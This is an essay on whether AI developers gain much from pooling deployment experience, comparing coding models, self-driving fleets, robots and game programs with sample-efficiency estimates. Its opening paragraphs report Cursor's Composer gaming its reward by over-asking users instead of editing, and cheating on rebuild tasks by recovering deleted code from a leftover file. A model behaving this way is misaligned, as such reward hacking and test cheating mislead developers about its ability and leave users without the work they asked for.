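Another problem arose because part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask the user questions instead of attempting risky edits. Asking is often sensible, but the reward never discouraged asking too much, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor's engineers noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward.

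Jackson and colleagues think cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because users who need working code will complain. That is true of cheating users can see, but in this case the engineers had to track how often the model edited code, and complaints would help even less with a hidden security flaw.

Most of Composer's ability came from other sources. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2 and 2.5 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor trained Composer 2 further on text that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning in realistic sessions with the same tools as the product. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes the result mainly to more training and a close match between the training tasks and the intended work.

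Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times more artificial tasks than Composer 2. Cursor describes one type in which an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model being trained has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests check the result. Composer sometimes cheated on these tasks as well, once by recovering part of the deleted code from a leftover file.

Deployment data can help even when the developer doesn't train on it directly. Cursor chose training tasks that reflect the full range of what programmers ask Composer to do, and it needs live use to learn that range. A sample of a few hundred thousand requests might be enough, so the benefit would not keep growing with the size of the fleet.

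### Trillions of tokens of programmers at work

Grok 4.5, a later model that Cursor trained with SpaceX's AI unit, SpaceXAI, used far more of Cursor's records of how programmers and agents work with code and software tools. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* puts the amount at "trillions of tokens". One trillion tokens equals over 1,300 working lives of conversation.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI claimed Grok 4.5 was better than some OpenAI and Anthropic models, but not their largest and latest. The companies also trained it on research papers, science problems, and tasks they had designed to be so difficult that even frontier models failed them. They didn't publish a comparison with the same model trained without Cursor's data, so it is impossible to tell how much the user records contributed.

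Training on a company's own records also makes a model harder to test. An earlier copy of Cursor's code accidentally got into Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an unfair advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's main coding test. Cursor left that score out of the announcement. Confidentiality is another risk, as The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* shows.

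The next models relied on other methods as well. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes having Grok 4.5 produce new example trajectories and using other models to filter out the bad ones. Grok 4.7 had a larger base model and a longer period of reinforcement learning, with more tasks that take many hours. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* gives these scores:

| Test | Grok 4.7 | Anthropic's Fable 5.1 |
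|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (software) | 46.3% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software) | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long computer tasks) | 37.6% | 57.9% |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 64.0% | 56.4% |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark (legal work) | 19.6% | 6.7% |

Grok was behind Anthropic's model on Cursor's own coding test and well ahead in law and electrical engineering. If records of programmers at work were decisive, its biggest leads should be in programming. This suggests that trillions of tokens of relevant experience are not enough to put an AI developer ahead, but the evidence is weak because Anthropic has records from its own coding agent and the two models differ in many other ways.

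### Self-driving cars

Driving fleets have collected experience for longer than language models have, and their mileage is easy to compare with a person's. Someone who drives 13,500 miles a year for 55 years covers about 740,000 miles. Waymo's taxis had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by September 2025, or about 170 driving lifetimes. Tesla announced in early 2026 that its customers had driven more than 8 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, or nearly 11,000 lifetimes and over 60 times Waymo's total.

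Waymo estimates that its cars had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over those 127 million miles than human drivers would have had in the same areas. That is too few miles for a good comparison of deaths alone, since American drivers have only a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Tesla also reports fewer crashes than average, but its figures describe the software and a human driver together, because its customers have to watch the road and take over when necessary.

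The number of miles driven was probably not what mattered most, because Tesla had more of them than Waymo but Waymo had driverless taxis first. In January 2026, when Tesla was only starting to remove the safety monitors from a few of its taxis in Austin, Waymo was already providing hundreds of thousands of paid driverless rides a week.

Waymo's cars have laser sensors and radar as well as cameras, use detailed maps that the company prepares in advance, and operate only in areas it has chosen. Waymo has also tested its software over billions of simulated miles. The comparison with Tesla shows that a company with good sensors, maps and simulation can succeed with far less experience. It doesn't show that Tesla's data were worthless, because Tesla set itself the harder task of driving almost anywhere using mainly cameras.

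Real miles are still useful for finding rare events. If a Waymo car encounters a mattress falling from a truck, engineers can recreate the scene in simulation and vary the speed, the weather and the position of other cars. One real event then becomes thousands of practice attempts, each with a clear result. A failed agent run is usually harder to recreate.

### Robots

Robots that handle objects have much less experience to learn from. In a 2025 article in *Science Robotics*, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a "100,000-year data gap". A person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and robots have no comparable data. The estimate is consistent with the size of the Llama 3 corpus, which contains about 11.7 trillion words and would take 93,000 years to read at 238 words a minute without a break.

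The gap was still very large in 2026. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist AI reported that it had collected 270,000 hours of real object handling, or about 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate it would have had about 790,000 hours, or 90 years, by November 2026, which is less than a thousandth of Goldberg's figure. Closing the rest of the gap at the same pace would take nearly 1,700 years. A robot may well learn more from an hour of handling objects than a language model learns from an hour of reading, so the true gap could be smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

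Goldberg recommends using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for useful work, then collecting data while they do it. His examples are Waymo and Ambi Robotics, a parcel-sorting robot company he co-founded. On this view, a fleet can't gather much experience until its robots are fairly competent, so that initial competence has to come from another source.

### Games

Game-playing programs are the clearest case of a large amount of experience making up for slow learning. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. It also won more than 99% of over 7,000 games against the public. The program had trained by playing the equivalent of about 45,000 years of games against itself in ten months. A professional's 15,000 hours of practice amount to less than two years of continuous play, so the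 program used over 20,000 times as much experience to reach a similar level.

OpenAI Five had several advantages that deployed language models lack. It could start as many games as its computers could run, and a loss did no harm. Every game had a clear winner, and the program received smaller rewards during play, such as for collecting gold. It mostly played against its current self, so its opponent improved as fast as it did. This kept the results close to even and therefore informative, unlike those of an agent that nearly always succeeds at routine work.

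The skill OpenAI Five gained from those 45,000 years was also narrow. It played with only 17 of the more than 100 characters in Dota 2 at the time.

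## Calculating whether pooled experience breaks even

The sample-efficiency ratio is the amount of experience a model needs to reach some level of skill, divided by the amount a person needs. For OpenAI Five, compared with a professional player, the ratio was over 20,000. If language models learned jobs that inefficiently, even a very large fleet might gather too little experience, whereas at a ratio of ten it might gather plenty. One can use an estimate of this ratio to test the volume version of the amortization argument, but the cost version needs a separate calculation in dollars.

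### How much more language models need

Frank estimated in 2023 that models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children do, and at least 1,000 times as much as the most literate adults. In *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models* (2025), Frank put the gap with children at a minimum of 1,000 to 10,000 times, and sometimes a million times.

These figures compare how much models and children receive, which may differ from how much they need. A frontier model can write software and summarize case law, and nobody knows how much less text it would need if it only had to match a 20-year-old. Frank also warns that researchers usually test models on complex reasoning and children on simple tasks with a lot of help. A fair ratio would compare how much input each needs to reach the same score on the same test.

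The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition, comes closer to this. Teams train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, which The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes as closer to what a person might encounter in 13 years. In the main test, a model is given pairs of sentences such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here", and is right if it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model was right 81% of the time after training on 10 million words, and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, and the combined judgments of 20 people score 96%. By the age of five, children have heard about 50 million words and process grammar much as adults do.

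If each tenfold increase in text kept adding five points, a model would reach 90% after about 630 million words, or 13 times as many as the child heard. It would reach 96% after 10 billion, or 200 times as many. Both ratios are far below 10,000, but the extrapolation is optimistic. Bazin and colleagues found that extra text did little for the kinds of sentence that models handled badly after 10 million words. One model could barely form questions correctly at any amount of text tested. The models also read their training text several times, often up to ten, and counting every reading would raise the ratios in proportion.

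The competition also gives some evidence on whether interaction makes learning more efficient, as Frank suggested. In 2025 it added a track in which a larger model could correct the writing of the model in training. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that models trained on plain text generally did better. Corrections from users may be more useful to a model that already writes well, but this result gives no reason to assume that a model learns more from a token of conversation than from a token of ordinary text.

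### How much more practice they need

Comparisons for practical skills are rougher and vary even more. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Patel, writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast, estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's previous 16 years as training. He also notes that a student, unlike a model in training, might practice a textbook problem only once or twice.

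*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives examples at both extremes of how much experience a program needs. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from about 18 years of human games and then played 13,300 years against itself. A person can become competitive in well under a year. EfficientZero V2 beat the human average across a set of Atari games after two hours of play. It learned to predict how each game would respond to its moves, then used those predictions to plan ahead.

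Steven Byrnes, a researcher who replied to the essay, objects to leaving simulated practice out of such comparisons. He argues that a program that needs millions of simulated games is still a slow learner, even if it plays few real ones. He is right if the aim is to compare machines with brains. But a developer with little real data needs to make the most of it, and Byrnes grants that simulated practice is useful when data are scarce and computing power is plentiful.

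Much of the variation comes from what the learner already knows. The LessWrong essay describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players couldn't recognize ladders, monsters or keys by sight. People took under two minutes to finish the original game and over 20 minutes to finish the disguised one. A program with no prior knowledge of such objects did about as well on a similar game with or without most of the disguises. The ratio is therefore largest when an experienced person competes with an untrained program, and it should be much smaller for a deployed model learning one more job. Patel expects pretraining to help less than this suggests.

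Making models larger helps, but only up to a point. DeepMind's Chinchilla study described a model's prediction error with the formula

error = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. If a developer has divided its computing power in the best way between a larger model and more text, α*A*/*N*^α equals β*B*/*D*^β. An infinitely large model would have no *A*/*N*^α term, so it could reach the same error with less text. The amount it needed would fall by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β), which is about 8.5 with the study's values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that size alone can't close a gap of thousands or millions. The formula covers pretraining, however, and may not apply to learning a job afterwards.

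### Learning within a conversation

Models learn much faster from text they have in view than from training. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 new text games whose rules contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Players had to discover the rules in five attempts, or ten for the hardest games. The models could consult records of their earlier attempts, but their weights stayed frozen.

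Claude Opus 5.5 reached an average peak score of 80.1 out of 100. The best human player reached 84.3, and the top five people averaged 75.1. Over all attempts, the model averaged 61.0 and the best human 53.5. The sample-efficiency ratio in these games is therefore close to one for the strongest models. The weaker GPT-5 Mini peaked at only 34.0.

The improvement depended on keeping the records. In a version of the test where the older Claude Opus 5 had the full history of earlier attempts, its score rose by 11.4 points between the early and late attempts, but without any history its score fell by 5.1 points. Frozen models also lose their history whenever a session ends, so a ratio near one within a conversation is of little use to other copies unless the developer can transfer the lesson to the weights.

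Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, tested a way to do this. A model attempted each of 749 programming tasks several times and could see its earlier attempts. The researchers then gave the model a digest of the whole record and had it write what it would do at each step in the record. They trained a copy that couldn't see the digest to make the same decisions. This required no further attempts at the tasks.

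| Model | Tasks solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| No experience | 5.3% |
| Record of experience in view | 76.4% |
| Trained to imitate the record | 8.0% |
| Trained on decisions made with hindsight | 51.4% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, with 9.6 times as many attempts | 17.7% |

Training on decisions made with hindsight kept 65% of the improvement the model got from having the record in view, while training it to imitate the record kept only 4%. Both methods used the same experience, so the sample-efficiency ratio depends heavily on the training method. But Gou and colleagues measured these scores on tasks the model had practiced, where it could retry and see test results. A deployment record usually contains only one attempt at a task, and developers want the model to apply what it learns to other tasks.

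No single ratio therefore applies to a fleet. For learning language from scratch, the evidence is consistent with ratios from about ten to 100,000 or more. For adding a skill to a capable model, 1,000 is a reasonable cautious assumption, and it matches the figure the anonymous commenter on Patel's essay suggested. Using a ratio of ten means assuming that methods like Gou and colleagues' will work on ordinary records.

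### The volume test

The volume test converts a year of the fleet's experience into human careers:

working lives gained = (processed tokens × new share × permitted share × distinct share × feedback share) / (human experience × sample-efficiency ratio).

The feedback share is the fraction of the remaining tokens that come with useful feedback. Human experience is the baseline of 745 million tokens per working life. A result of one means the fleet learns as much in a year as one person does in a 40-year career.

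At its May 2026 rate, Google's fleet would process 3.84 × 10^16 tokens in a year. If all its use resembled 50-step agent runs, the share of new tokens would be 1/25.5, or about 1.5 × 10^15 tokens. The other shares and the ratio in the table are assumptions, chosen to show a cautious case and a generous one.

| Factor | Cautious case | Generous case | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted share (assumed) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 times |
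| Distinct share (assumed) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 times |
| Feedback share (assumed) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 times |
| Sample-efficiency ratio (assumed) | 1,000 | 10 | 100 times |
| Working lives gained in a year | 0.4 | 5,000 | 12,500 times |

In the cautious case, the three shares leave 3 × 10^11 tokens, and a model with a ratio of 1,000 needs 7.45 × 10^11 to learn what a person learns in a career. In the generous case, 3.8 × 10^13 tokens remain and the model needs only 7.45 × 10^9.

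The sample-efficiency ratio affects the results most. Changing only this ratio raises the cautious result from 0.4 working lives to 40, while changing only the permitted share raises it to one. With Frank's upper figure of 100,000 for the ratio, the cautious result would fall to about two months of one person's experience. Better token counts would change the results much less. Using the middle estimate of ten trillion new tokens a day would multiply both results by 2.4, and using Google's estimated volume for the year to May 2026 instead of its latest rate would roughly halve them.

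Multiplying the shares is correct only if each one describes the tokens that remain after the previous step. Suppose a developer is allowed to use half of its new tokens, and half of all new tokens come with useful feedback. If permission and feedback were unrelated, a quarter of the tokens would have both. But none would if all the feedback were in business records that the developer can't use, and half would if it were all in the permitted records. Feedback such as test results is probably more common in business records, so multiplying separate averages is likely to overstate how many tokens remain.

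The distinct share also depends on volume. Under the square-root rule for distinct situations, a fleet ten times as large would have a distinct share of about 0.003 instead of 0.01. Keeping the share at 0.01 would therefore overstate the benefit of a larger fleet.

### Dividing the result among occupations

In the generous case, the fleet's 5,000 working lives of experience are spread across everything people ask about rather than concentrated in one occupation. By the earlier estimate, under 12% of ChatGPT messages are specific to an occupation. If 12% of Google's effective experience were too, that would leave about 600 working lives, or 1.2 per occupation if spread evenly over 500 occupations. In the cautious case, each occupation would get the equivalent of less than a day and a half of one person's conversation.

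By this measure, the generous fleet learns fast. A person gains only a fortieth of a working life in a year, and the fleet would gain 48 times as much in every occupation at once. The cautious fleet would learn each job far more slowly than a single trainee. In practice, programming would get much more than an equal share of the experience and roofing much less, so the fleet could easily pass the test for programming and fail it for roofing. Skills common to many occupations, such as writing a clear email, would also get more practice than this division accounts for.

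### Does the test discount the same thing twice?

A supporter of pooling could fairly object that the volume test discounts for repetition twice. It removes repeated examples from the fleet's records, then divides by the sample-efficiency ratio, which is high partly because a model needs to see the same lesson many times. The test also counts every token of people's experience, though that experience is repetitive too and most of it comes with no clear feedback. Without the discounts for repetition and feedback, the cautious result would be about 400 working lives instead of 0.4.

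The objection holds for ratios like Frank's, which compare unfiltered text on both sides. It is much weaker for ratios measured on practice tasks, which developers have already selected and supplied with a way to check the answers. If a model needs 1,000 graded attempts where a person needs one, a million ungraded chats don't replace those attempts. Estimates should therefore use a ratio measured on the same kind of data that remains in the numerator. Until someone measures this ratio for deployment records, the cautious result is probably too low by an unknown amount.

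Pooling is supposed to make up for slow learning, but a fleet passes the test easily only if its models learn fairly fast. A model with a ratio near one could learn a job from a single workplace, so pooled records would help it but wouldn't be necessary.

### The cost test

The cost version of the argument needs no estimate of tokens. If training a skill into a model costs *C*, and teaching one person the same skill costs *c*, pooling is cheaper when more than *C*/*c* copies use it in place of trained people. If training costs $100 million and teaching one person costs $50,000, the break-even point is

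$100,000,000 / $50,000 = 2,000 copies.

Developers that can run millions of agents should easily pass this test for bookkeeping or common programming work. They could spend $10 billion on a skill and break even at 200,000 copies. But the test assumes that the training succeeds and leaves out the cost of running the copies.

The break-even cost of training depends on how many copies use the skill, which can be far fewer than the fleet. If three copies do the work of Patel's biologist, who identifies immune cells on her laboratory's slides, training has to cost less than $150,000 to beat teaching three people at $50,000 each. If a new colleague could learn the work in a week for $1,000, the limit falls to $3,000. Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that it doesn't pay to build a separate training process for every such task, and that human workers are valuable because they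 don't need one.

For rare skills, the developer can put the lesson in the conversation instead of training the model on it. Reading costs $2 per million tokens with Anthropic's Sonnet 5, so a 30,000-token guide to the laboratory's slides costs six cents each time a model reads it. Spending $100 million to avoid that cost would break even only after about 1.7 billion sessions. Gou and colleagues' results suggest that a model may also use a lesson better when it's in the conversation than when it's in the weights. But this approach doesn't work for skills that take more experience than a model can read at once.

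### When training has to be repeated

Baseten, a company that sells infrastructure for running models, describes retraining after a change in the data as ordinary engineering. It still costs money each time. Let *C*ᵣ be the cost of each later round of training and *c*ᵣ the cost of bringing one person up to date. After *k* updates, pooling is cheaper above

(*C* + *kC*ᵣ) / (*c* + *kc*ᵣ) copies.

Suppose tax rules change every year, and an accountant who cost $50,000 to train needs a $2,000 course after each change. After nine updates, each accountant has cost $68,000. If each model update costs $10 million, the break-even point rises from 2,000 copies to about 2,800. If the developer has to spend the full $100 million again each time, it rises to about 14,700 and approaches 50,000 with further updates.

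Frequent change therefore makes pooling less worthwhile only where people can adapt more cheaply than models. If the accountants also had to start again each year, the break-even point would stay at 2,000. Employers also have to pay to train replacements when people retire or change jobs, whereas a developer can copy a trained model for as long as its skills remain current.

Baseten is more concerned about whether a developer can specify the training at all. A company can list in advance what a good document summary requires, but an employee's job includes tasks that nobody thought to list. The cost *C* is therefore much harder to estimate for a whole job than for one known skill.

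### Buying experience instead

A developer that easily passes the cost test may still have no use for its deployment records. The test compares training a model with training people, but the developer could also train the model on experience it has bought or simulated. If that experience is better, the deployment records are useful only to the extent that adding them improves the model further.

Developers already buy a lot of experience. Patel reports that companies supplying expert examples and practice tasks earn billions of dollars a year. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models for training. It also proposes using screen capture and head-mounted cameras to record 1,000 people in each job for four months, which would produce over 300 years of experience per job.

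If each person received $20,000 for taking part, this would cost $20 million per job, or $10 billion for 500 jobs. The recordings would contain about 8.3 working lives per job. With a ratio of ten, a model would learn as much from them as a person learns in 0.83 of a working life, compared with 1.2 from a year of the fleet's records in the generous case. With a ratio of 1,000 and the cautious shares, a model would learn more than 80 times as much from the recordings as from the fleet's records. These figures favor the recordings because they don't discount the recordings for repetition or missing feedback. But the developer could choose which jobs to record, obtain permission in advance, and pay the workers to explain their decisions.

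Forethought expects this amount of data to be enough only after AI researchers have found learning methods about as efficient as people's. Its forecast therefore depends on lowering the ratio, which would make very large fleets less necessary. Forethought also acknowledges that skills specific to one role would take longer to learn, because a model would have to shadow the one person who does the job.

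One argument for deployment data is that a fleet's records show the mistakes models make, which examples bought from experts may leave out. An expert who never drops the leading zeros from an invoice number is unlikely to demonstrate how to recover from that mistake. The fleet also produces its records as a by-product of paid work. But a developer could find the common failures in a modest sample of records and pay experts to correct them, so only rare failures require searching the whole fleet's records.

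Forethought suggests that developers could win over firms that fear helping their competitors by paying a firm more than it expects to earn from keeping its data, or by training a model that only that firm can use. An exclusive model might satisfy the firm, but its experience would no longer be pooled across firms. Only the copies working for that firm would then count in the cost test, and at $100 million for training against $50,000 a person, the firm would need to employ more than 2,000 copies in that one job to pass.

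### Simulating experience

Simulation can multiply a small amount of real experience. The LessWrong essay describes Dreamer 4, a program that used 2,500 hours of recorded play, equivalent to about 15 months of full-time work, to learn to predict what happens in the video game Minecraft. It then practiced inside its own predictions and learned to find diamonds without ever playing the real game. Earlier programs used 100 times as much data and did worse.

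A similar approach can help with text. In another experiment the essay describes, researchers trained a model to write new documents related to ones in its corpus, then added these to the training text. On knowledge questions, this gave up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given.

The value of simulated experience depends on how accurate the simulator is. Minecraft has fixed rules, and 2,500 hours of play show most of what can happen. Nobody has built a comparable simulator of an insurance office, where an agent's email might annoy a customer who complains to a regulator three months later. For software work, developers can often run the real program and its tests, so they need the fleet's records less. For work that depends on how people react, they would need real records to build and check a simulator, and firms are least willing to share those records.
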